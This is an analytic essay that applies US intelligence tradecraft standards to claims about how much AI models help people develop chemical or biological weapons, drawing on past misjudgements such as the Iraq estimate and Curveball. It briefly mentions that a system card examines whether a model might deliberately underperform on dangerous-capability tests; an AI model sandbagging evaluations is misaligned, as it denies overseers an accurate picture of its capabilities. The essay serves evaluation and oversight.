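# Applying intelligence analysis standards to claims that AI helps people develop chemical or biological weapons

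## What an uplift claim is and what analytic standards require

An uplift claim says how much an AI model helps a person do something, here make a chemical or biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers all make these claims, and companies rely on them to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to restrict it. Companies report their tests of a new model in a system card, a document published with the model. In a typical claim, from the *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon".

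That sentence is hard to interpret. "Could" covers everything from a remote possibility to near certainty. Anthropic adds that it holds the judgement "with some uncertainty", which might mean that the tests were few, that their results conflicted, or that nobody knows how test results carry over to a real attempt. "Meaningfully" doesn't specify how large the uplift is. It could describe a rise in a person's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, or from one in four to one in two. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the previous model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It is unclear whether "significantly" means more than "meaningfully", and the two sentences are also about different people.

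This is one line of a summary, and about fifteen pages on the chemical and biological tests come later in the card. But many people who act on a system card probably read little beyond the summary.

### Uplift, baseline and the kinds of evidence

Uplift is the extra success a person has at a task with an AI model, compared with the same person using other available resources. The baseline is what people achieve without the model, usually with internet access only, which Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes as "the most easily accessible alternative". A model can answer every question correctly and still give no uplift if a search engine would have served as well. Because people learn from their first attempt at a task, researchers compare separate groups with and without the model instead of testing the same person twice.

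Public evidence on uplift comes in five kinds. The cheapest to produce is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score a model. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, consists of troubleshooting problems from laboratory work, and Anthropic compares Claude's score with those of scientists answering in their own speciality. Because no user takes part, a benchmark measures what the model knows but not how much anyone would gain from using it.

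In a red-team study, people act as hostile users to see what a model would help them do. Often they write a plan and specialists grade it. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude, and biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In laboratory trials, participants do bench work on harmless tasks, with or without a model. These trials are expensive and few. Anthropic's 2024 pilot trial had eight participants.

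In expert forecasts, biologists, security specialists and experienced forecasters give numerical estimates of the probability of an AI-assisted attack, or of how much a new model capability would raise it. Unlike the other evidence, a forecast adds no new observations, so its value depends on how well the forecasters understand that evidence.

Lastly, companies monitor how customers use their models and sometimes report what they find. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Reports like this describe people pursuing their own purposes, which no experiment can reproduce. But those purposes have to be inferred, and there is no comparison group to show what the same people would have managed without the model.

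For any of these tests, a reader also needs to know whether the model had its safeguards on, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get from it. A test with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary customer would get, while a test with them off shows what the model could contribute without those restrictions, which is why Anthropic gave its plan-writers a Claude without safeguards. If a model does poorly with safeguards on, it may have little relevant knowledge, or it may have a great deal and have refused to help.

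Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organisations the company has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same arrangement applies to the pair that succeeded version 5.1 in November. The claim about "a known weapon" concerns Mythos 5.1, so it does not describe what a member of the public would get from Fable. The Anthropic card is not quite consistent about the safeguards on Mythos 5.1. Its summary says the model has "more permissive safeguards" in biology, while its notes on method describe the same configuration as having none. There is also a "helpful-only" version from the training process, which has no safeguards.

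### Where the standards came from

Intelligence agencies have long had to make similar judgements about matters that other people hide, using inconclusive evidence. The United States adopted written rules for such analysis after two failures. The agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 they wrongly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, an error that came to light after the 2003 invasion. The research organisation RAND quotes the official commission on the Iraq failure, which found that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". RAND considers analysis central to both failures, although poor sources also contributed to the Iraq error, and poor relations between the CIA and the FBI contributed to the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks.

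Congress responded in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The act's provisions on analysis are now in the U.S. Code under *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. They required the Director to put someone in charge of the quality of finished intelligence and barred that person from producing any. Under the act, reviewers should check whether a product describes the quality and reliability of its sources, expresses uncertainty or confidence properly, separates the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgements, and includes alternative analyses where appropriate.

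Thomas Fingar had to carry out the reform as the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis. In *From Mandate to Results* (2024), he recalls that the agencies resented a law that seemed to blame every analyst for the failings of a few. He writes that most of the required tradecraft was "essentially a repackaging of longstanding approaches and methods". The Iraq estimate made the work urgent. Fingar expected Congress to judge the reform by the products of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares such estimates, so he and the council's director made a point of demonstrating the new standards in those products.

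Fingar thinks the quality of analysis improved under the standards, and he cites President Bush's remark that Fingar had restored the president's confidence in the agencies' analysis. But he doesn't count how many judgements turned out right or wrong, so his account doesn't show that the standards made analysis more accurate. The standards list what a reader needs to judge a claim, and a claim that provides all of it can still be false.

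### The nine tradecraft standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The version now in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later technical amendments on annual training and the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards. The table explains these standards in plain words, with an example of what each would mean for an uplift claim.

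| Tradecraft standard | What the analyst must do | A question it raises about an uplift claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Who ran the test, on which version of the model, with how many people? |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely something is and how much confidence the evidence allows, and explain the doubt | Is "could" one chance in twenty or four in five? |
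| 3. Assumptions | Keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgements | Does the claim presume that a good written plan leads to good laboratory work? |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations | Did plans score higher because the model writes well, or because their authors understood more? |
| 5. Relevance | Address what the customer needs to know, and the implications | Does the result bear on the decision to release the model? |
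| 6. Argument | Put the main message first, support it, and acknowledge contrary information | Does the summary include the tests that found no effect? |
| 7. Change | Explain how the judgement differs from earlier ones, or that it does not | Did new evidence change the finding, or a new definition of the threshold? |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible, including difficult ones | Could any later finding show the claim to be wrong? |
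| 9. Visuals | Use charts and tables where they make things clearer | Does the chart show the baseline group? |

The first four standards closely follow the 2004 act and matter most for uplift claims. The second requires analysts to take their probability words from a fixed scale and to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. The third defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst must state it and explain how the judgement would change if it proved incorrect. Analysts should also, where appropriate, name indicators, which are developments that would change their minds. A company could do the same by announcing before a trial which result would lead it to revise its assessment.

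Under the eighth standard, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Anthropic said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with a basic scientific background. That is a sensible reason for precaution, but it is almost impossible to get wrong as a judgement, and an intelligence analyst would also have to give the reader an estimate.

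ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a companion directive numbered 206, requires analysts to give a citation wherever a judgement depends on a source, preferably to the most original source available. They add a source descriptor, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality, including its age, access to the facts, expertise, motives and the possibility of deception. For the small laboratory pilot of 2024, a descriptor might read "run by the model's developer, eight participants, basic tasks, a model since superseded". The directive also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which should explain where the evidence as a whole is strong or weak, which sources matter most to the main judgements, and which of them conflict. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a supplementary standard for publicly and commercially available information,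 which would include most uplift evidence.

### System cards beside intelligence products

Both directives govern analytic products, the finished assessments that agencies send to policymakers, and neither binds companies. But a system card, like an intelligence estimate, draws a judgement from incomplete evidence to inform a decision, and good ones already follow some of the standards without citing them. The Anthropic card opens with its main findings. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from the company's earlier rating of very low, and explains the change, as the seventh standard requires, by citing recent incident disclosures. Companies also publish risk reports, which argue for an overall level of risk at greater length. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its chapter on models that might act against their developers' intentions, sets out numbered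 claims with likelihood words and includes a section on limitations. One of its phrases, "somewhat unlikely", is not on the directive's scale.

The differences are mostly in who writes the assessment and who checks it. Anthropic built the model, ran most of the tests in-house, wrote the card and decided on the release. Outside evaluators contribute to risk determinations under the framework Anthropic uses to meet Californian and European rules, but Anthropic makes the determinations. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urged the company to work with third parties on independent risk assessments and to run more evaluations with human participants. The risk report does contain a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

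Intelligence agencies are not very open either. Fingar reported the agencies' performance to Congress only in aggregate and told each agency its own weaknesses in private. ODNI's sourcing directive requires agencies to remove the sourcing from products intended for the public, so a citizen may learn more about the evidence from a system card than from a declassified estimate. But the agencies keep a complete version, with every source attached, for readers with the right clearance. That arrangement would suit uplift studies fairly well, since some of their details are too hazardous to publish.

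The finding in the Mythos 5.1 card also has a different purpose from an estimate, which describes or predicts the world. The finding places the model relative to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A model can be over the threshold while an attack remains very improbable, so it would be a mistake to read the finding as a forecast.

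### Do the standards suit experiments?

A scientist might object that uplift trials already have their own standards, which are stricter in some ways than Directive 203, and that a phrase like "roughly even chance" would be less precise than a confidence interval. Intelligence analysts work from secret reports, some of them by people who are lying, about events that happen once. The researchers who run an uplift trial choose the participants, assign them at random, count the successes and calculate how easily chance could have produced the difference.

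The scientist is right about the trial itself, and the directive allows for this. ODNI tells analysts to apply the standards in a way that fits a product's purpose and "the type and scope of its underlying source information". But deception is more relevant to experiments than the scientist supposes. The Anthropic card has a section on whether the model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, and readers should also weigh the motives of a developer that reports on its own product.

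The larger difficulty is generalizing from a trial to real weapons development. Suppose that people with a model wrote better plans than people with the internet alone. Concluding that the model would help people develop weapons requires assuming that the volunteers resemble the people who would really try, that the graders' marks track whether a plan would work, that someone who can write a plan can also carry it out, and that the model in the trial resembles the ones people can use now. The trial's confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that these assumptions are wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its own experiments, calling text-based trials "imperfect proxies for real-world scenarios", which also involve access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. An analyst working under Directive 203 would have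 to state which of these assumptions the claim depends on and explain how the claim would change if they were wrong.

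## Past misjudgements of chemical and biological weapons

An estimative failure is an intelligence judgement that proved badly wrong, or that analysts stated with far more certainty than their evidence allowed. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. Even a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong. An analyst who gives each of ten developments a 70 percent chance should expect about three not to happen, and those misses don't show that the method was bad.

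The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) opens with a similar warning that meticulous analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. Judging how well analysts worked requires knowing what evidence they had and what they wrote about it. This section covers Iraq in the most detail because official inquiries obtained that record. The records of the other cases are thinner, and people still dispute what happened in some of them.

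### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The National Intelligence Estimate of 1 October 2002 gave the joint view of the US intelligence agencies on Iraq's weapons. Senators asked for it during the debate about going to war, and the agencies produced it in less than three weeks. They judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that most parts of its biological programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They thought Iraq had restarted production of chemical agent and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes, much of it made in the previous year.

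After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found almost none of this. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the Silberman-Robb Commission, a presidential inquiry also known as the WMD Commission, compares the group's findings with the estimate. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent by 1992. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed chemical weapons production. It did conclude that Saddam Hussein had never abandoned his intention to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, so the agencies had been roughly right about his intentions.

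The commission told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements, the Arms Control Association reported. But it did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and failed to account for old stocks. It said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew. The Senate committee, which worked through the underlying reports before looking at post-war discoveries, similarly found that most of the major judgements overstated the intelligence or had no support in it.

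### Curveball

Until 2000, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. They later judged that it did have them, largely because of one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service refused to let American officers question him. It passed its debriefings to the human-intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.

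According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, nobody properly checked Curveball. The DIA's collectors considered themselves a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. The analysts could test only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, which it was. They could not establish whether he had been where he claimed.

Several signs suggested that he was unreliable. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile units took. Analysts set the images aside, or suggested that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive satellite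 surveillance.

In autumn 2002 a representative of the handling service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be inventing his story. The division chief later recalled thinking this was "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources. Other officials disputed parts of his account, but the commission was sure the doubts were widely known inside the CIA. It found no evidence that anyone told Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, about them before he used Curveball's claims in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

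Three other people had each given one report of mobile plants. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but it failed to recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another withdrew his story in 2003. Readers of the estimate saw only a reference to multiple sources. They also read that the agencies considered Curveball "credible", which analysts apparently used to mean technically plausible but most readers would take to mean trustworthy.

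Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. After the invasion, his former supervisors said they had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. When the CIA questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the mobile facilities used.

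A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from the confidence about biological ones. The rest came mainly from a chain of inferences. Imagery analysts saw a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used in moving chemical weapons. They inferred from this and other signs that Iraq was moving such weapons again, and others inferred from the number of shipments that it had resumed production. The Senate committee calls this "layering", which means building each assessment on the last without carrying its uncertainty forward. As an invented example, if each of three steps has a 70 percent chance of being right given the step before, the whole chain has a chance of about one in three. A reader who sees only the final step, stated confidently, cannot tell how uncertain the chain is.

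### How the 1990s filled the gaps

Analysts in 2002 had in mind that intelligence agencies had previously underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. Before the Gulf War, US agencies had thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to about 30,000. Inspectors had also found a much more advanced nuclear programme than expected. According to Britain's Butler Review, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), that discovery led Britain to move its estimate of the earliest date Iraq could have a nuclear weapon forward by at least two years.

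Analysts remembered the underestimates, but there had also been an overestimate. In November 1990 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's national assessments, relied on a single detailed report to put Iraq's chemical stocks at between 15,000 and 22,000 tonnes. The report was wrong on several points, and the committee soon cut the figure sharply. The Butler Review expressed some sympathy, since war was close and military planners needed to know the worst case.

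UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and the Senate committee found that US agencies then had no human source in the country reporting on chemical or biological weapons. With little new information, analysts assumed that Iraq was behaving as it had in the 1980s. The Silberman-Robb Commission considered this a fair hypothesis, but found that it "hardened into a presumption" and that analysts then in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no such weapons. They did not use the established procedures for challenging assumptions, such as assigning someone to argue the opposite case. Intelligence collectors were told to find out where the weapons were, on the assumption that they existed.

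When searches in Iraq found nothing, analysts did not treat this as evidence that the weapons might not exist. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker said of Iraq's suspected mobile biological weapons plants that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden" (UNSCOM was the UN inspection body). When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a suspected site, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

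That reasoning is wrong. Inspectors are almost certain to find nothing if there are no weapons, and less certain to find nothing if weapons are hidden, because the search might uncover them. A failed search should therefore lower the probability of weapons, if only slightly. Suppose an analyst starts at 80 percent and believes that a search would miss hidden weapons 70 percent of the time. One failed search should lower the probability to about 74 percent, and five independent ones to about 40 percent. If the inspectors kept making the same mistake, the searches were not independent and the probability should fall by less, but it should never rise.

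Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Senate committee left officials' public statements about Iraq to a second phase of its work, so its finding covers only the analysis, not how politicians used it.

### What the public was told

At the same time, the US agencies published an unclassified white paper with key judgements adapted from the classified estimate. The Senate committee compared the two versions line by line.

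| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably a few hundred tonnes, with no mention of the lack of information |
| Drone under development | Probably for biological attack, with a dissent from Air Force intelligence | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological attack, with no dissent |
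| Biological attack on the United States | Discussed separately, as something Iraq might attempt in extreme circumstances | Added to the judgement on Iraq's biological weapons |

The official in charge told the committee that he had removed "we" for reasons of style. He did not yet know whether the paper would name an author, and without one "we" would have referred to nobody. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was a judgement. The committee nonetheless concluded that the edits misrepresented the agencies' views to the public. If he was telling the truth, doubtful assessments could become statements of fact without anyone intending to deceive.

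Some caveats were lost even earlier, between the estimate's text and its key judgements. One State Department analyst said that the key judgements did not properly reflect the text, which mattered because many readers read nothing else. A CIA biological analyst said that the flat statement that Iraq had these weapons should have included one of the text's caveats.

In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that Iraq had a chemical weapons programme, "although there is very little intelligence relating to it", and that it might have hidden small quantities of weapons. In a dossier published that September, the British government said that Iraq had recently produced chemical and biological agents. The change partly reflected new reports received in between, but the Butler Review found that post-war checks had "thrown doubt on a high proportion" of the human sources (excerpted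 in Fox News' *Raw Data*). The review also concluded that the dossier's language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed (RFE/RL, 2004).

### Would better method have changed the answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* that better analytic methods would have made the intelligence agencies less certain about Iraq but would not have reversed their mistaken conclusion. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, Jervis thought the real failure was the estimate's certainty, and he doubted that hard questions from policymakers would have led to a substantially different analysis.

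The Senate committee's interviews support him. Most of the analysts it asked said that more time would have improved the wording but not changed their fundamental judgements. A senior official said that outside reviewers would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. The evidence available in 2002 probably would not have led a careful analyst to conclude that Iraq had secretly destroyed its stocks and then declined to prove it.

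Still, the revision might have been larger than Jervis allows. Without Curveball, the judgement on biological weapons would probably have returned to that of the late 1990s, that Iraq could have such weapons and was probably working on them. That is much weaker than saying with high confidence that Iraq has them, and a policymaker deciding whether to give inspectors another six months might well act differently on it. Analytic standards can't supply missing facts, but they can stop analysts from presenting a suspicion as knowledge.

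### Three more overestimates

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies had used toxin weapons in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described aircraft releasing a "yellow rain" that made people ill, and an American laboratory had reported fungal toxins in a sample of vegetation. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then showed that the yellow spots were largely pollen and resembled honeybee droppings. They later watched showers of bee droppings fall in Thailand. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins, and when American investigators questioned refugees again, many accounts proved second-hand or inconsistent.

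The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and some researchers still believe that attacks of some kind took place. But its certainty in 1981 depended on very few samples and on interviews with people already thought to be victims. Investigators had no baseline for comparison, because they did not know what was on leaves in places where nobody had reported an attack.

Physical evidence was equally thin in the al-Shifa case. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. Officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons production. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample, collected near the site for the CIA, that reportedly contained a chemical associated with nerve agents. The factory turned out to be an important producer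 of medicines. In 2004 the official commission on the September 11 attacks recorded that President Clinton and his senior advisers still stood by their judgement, but that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate it. The lack of corroboration does not prove the judgement false, but one sample that nobody outside the government could re-examine did not justify how confidently officials spoke.

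The last case is a forecast from *World at Risk*, a report published in December 2008 by a US commission chaired by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. The report judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The commission relied on interviews with officials and specialists, the spread of biotechnology and terrorist groups' known ambitions. No attack of the kind it feared took place.

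The date passing without an attack doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since something with a 55 percent chance fails to happen 45 percent of the time. But the forecast was poorly worded. "More likely than not" covers everything from 51 percent to near certainty, and the condition about decisive action let the commissioners say afterwards that the world had heeded them. The evidence they cited was also mostly about what terrorists might become able to do, rather than how often a group would choose this kind of weapon and succeed with it. There were few past cases from which to estimate that.

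### Underestimates

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then enlarged its programme, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western agencies suspected a violation. After an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, US analysts blamed an accident at a military site, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The analysts were right about the accident, but they missed the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. He and later defectors described a network employing tens of thousands of people.

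The civilian cover had worked, and Western governments had no senior source. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, having decided they had little military use, and this may also have mattered. An analyst who agreed would have found it hard to imagine a rival investing so heavily in them.

Meselson, who had rightly doubted that yellow rain was a weapon, for some years considered plausible the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In the early 1990s he led the team whose fieldwork in Russia confirmed that the cause was a leak from a military facility. His doubt had misled him this time, so a general habit of scepticism isn't enough to prevent error.

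Intelligence agencies had hardly assessed Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, before it released nerve agent in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed about twenty people. After Matsumoto, the police concentrated on a local resident who had reported the attack and whose wife was gravely ill from it. They later found chemical traces near the group's compound but did not raid it before the subway attack. Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee found that American agencies had paid the group almost no attention, although it had an office in New York and had bought equipment in the United States. The agencies were watching states and political militants, and Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy sect with doctrines about the end of the world, did not resemble either.

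The group had also tried for years to make biological weapons, and outsiders noticed nothing. Those attempts failed, and writers disagree about why. Kathleen Vogel, writing for Centrum Balticum, is among those who stress the role of practical skill in past programmes.

US and British analysts both assessed al-Qaeda's biological weapons work. After US forces reached the group's camps in Afghanistan in late 2001, documents and sites there gave American analysts far more information, and the WMD Commission concluded that the programme was further advanced than US agencies had believed. British analysts had judged that al-Qaeda was developing biological weapons. The Butler Review considers that judgement confirmed by the discovery of a laboratory in Kandahar and by evidence that the group had recruited scientists, though it concedes that the earlier evidence "was not detailed". The British judgement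 was right despite thin evidence, but British analysts later relied on thin evidence about Iraq and were wrong. The laboratory and recruitment show that al-Qaeda was trying to develop biological weapons, but not that it had a working one.

These cases are linked. The Senate committee thought that analysts were more willing to believe the worst about Iraq because they had been surprised in 1991 to find that they had underestimated it, and had then been criticised after the September 11 attacks.

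### What the cases can and cannot teach

These well-known failures are a selected sample, because governments set up inquiries after disasters. If American troops had found stockpiles in Iraq, hardly anyone would have asked whether the agencies had overstated their certainty or relied on an untested defector, even though they would still have done both. Without a comparable study of judgements that turned out well, nobody can say how often a single-source judgement is wrong, or whether an analyst who drops a caveat is usually right anyway.

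The way in which errors come to light also distorts the sample. An overestimate becomes visible when someone gains access and finds nothing, as in Iraq. An underestimate becomes visible when a defector talks or a group attacks. Most estimates meet neither test, so the cases don't reveal whether agencies tend to err high or low, and they give no reason to suppose that today's claims about AI are exaggerated, or that they are too mild. They do show how particular errors happen, and five of these recur often enough to be worth naming:

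- One weak source carrying a judgement. Curveball's hundred reports looked like a body of evidence and were the word of one man. Likewise, several documents about AI uplift may all cite a single small trial.
- Absence of evidence read as concealment, or as safety. Analysts took empty sites in Iraq as proof of good hiding, and the silence around Aum Shinrikyo gave nobody cause for alarm. A failure to find something is informative only to the extent that the search would have found it.
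- Capability confused with intent. The Senate committee found that analysts presumed that if Iraq could do something to advance its weapons, it would. What a model could help someone do doesn't show how many people want to do it.
- Caveats lost in summaries. "We judge" disappeared from the white paper on Iraq for the sake of style. The summary of a system card is exposed to the same kind of editing.
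- Assuming that others will work as we would. Analysts thought that a government with innocent purposes would buy its equipment openly, but Iraq used front companies for perfectly legitimate goods as well. Researchers who design an uplift trial have to guess how an attacker would go about the task, and their guess may owe a good deal to how they would do it themselves.

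## Uplift for whom, compared with what, and how much

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues write in the executive summary of *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) that capabilities once confined to state programmes are "increasingly available to new actors", which they attribute to AI together with cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. They may well be right, but the sentence can't be tested as written because it doesn't specify which actors they mean, how much more those actors can now do, or how much of the change comes from AI.

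"Meaningful uplift" has the same problem. Anyone measuring it must first specify the user, the baseline, the task, the outcome, the model with its safeguards, and the date, because changing any of these can change the result.

The user might be a novice, a trained scientist, an organised group or a state. A model that explains ordinary laboratory technique well could help a novice a great deal and a working biologist hardly at all. A state can usually hire people who already have the knowledge a model offers, so it might gain time or secrecy but little new ability.

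The baseline matters just as much. Suppose that 5 percent of people succeed at a task with the 2021 internet, 9 percent with today's internet and free AI models, and 10 percent with a newly released model. The new model doubles the success rate compared with the 2021 baseline but raises it by only one percentage point compared with today's. A fixed baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed, while a current one shows what this release adds. But if companies use only current baselines, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total keeps growing. Seven releases that each raise the success rate by a tenth nearly double it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic addressed this by assessing both how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models and what the risk would be if the whole industry had models and practices like its own.

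Readers can easily confuse a trial's task with the outcome it measures. In Anthropic's planning trial, the task was to write a plan and the outcome was a score on a rubric. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had the model Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. But Anthropic reports that all participants' plans had "critical failures". If the graders had counted only plans without a critical failure, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift.

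Some researchers measure harm instead of performance. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers real misuse of its models, defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. By that definition, someone who learns a lot from a model but then fails to cause harm has had no uplift, whereas a trial that measures performance can find a large uplift on a harmless task.

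The answer can also depend on whether an assessment takes account of safeguards. Anthropic said in February that its more capable models might meet its threshold for helping novices, which concerns what the models can do. It also said that, with safeguards taken into account, the models added "very low but not negligible" catastrophic risk.

A trial's date matters because companies replace models faster than researchers can repeat trials. The February report summarises the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, but the summary's planning-trial figures come from Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need its stronger safeguards, and Opus 4.6 already had them. That is a sensible way to assign safeguards, but it means no trial measured how much Opus 4.6 would have helped the participants.

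### The companies' thresholds

AI companies' thresholds define only some of these terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The definition gives no baseline for comparison and no measure of how much help is significant.

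CB-2 covers novel weapons and is defined more exactly. The model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic's footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The footnotes also set the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. These definitions come from version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

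OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, come from the framework it published in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, so the definitions may have changed. Google DeepMind's term is "critical capability level", and the table gives its September 2025 definition.

| Threshold | User | Help that counts | Baseline in the definition |
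|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significant help towards a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist in developing a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | People with basic relevant training | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
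| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | An expert, or no human user at all | Enabling a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the work without people | None |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Unspecified reference scenarios |

Unlike the others, Google DeepMind's definition uses expected harm, which depends on how many people try and how much damage they would do, as well as on what the model can do. So a company can't apply the definition from test results alone.

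The same finding can place a model above one threshold but not another. Suppose researchers showed that a model lets science graduates complete a task they could not have completed with the tools of 2021, but that a rival's free model would help them just as much. If the task were a good proxy for making a known weapon, the model would meet OpenAI's High level. Whether it met CB-1 would depend on a baseline that Anthropic hasn't specified, and it would not meet CB-2, because the weapon is not novel.

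Something similar happened when Anthropic changed its own definition. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. In May 2026 Anthropic replaced this with the wording about substituting for scarce expertise. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then said in its August risk report that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. Significant help might have been enough to meet the February one.

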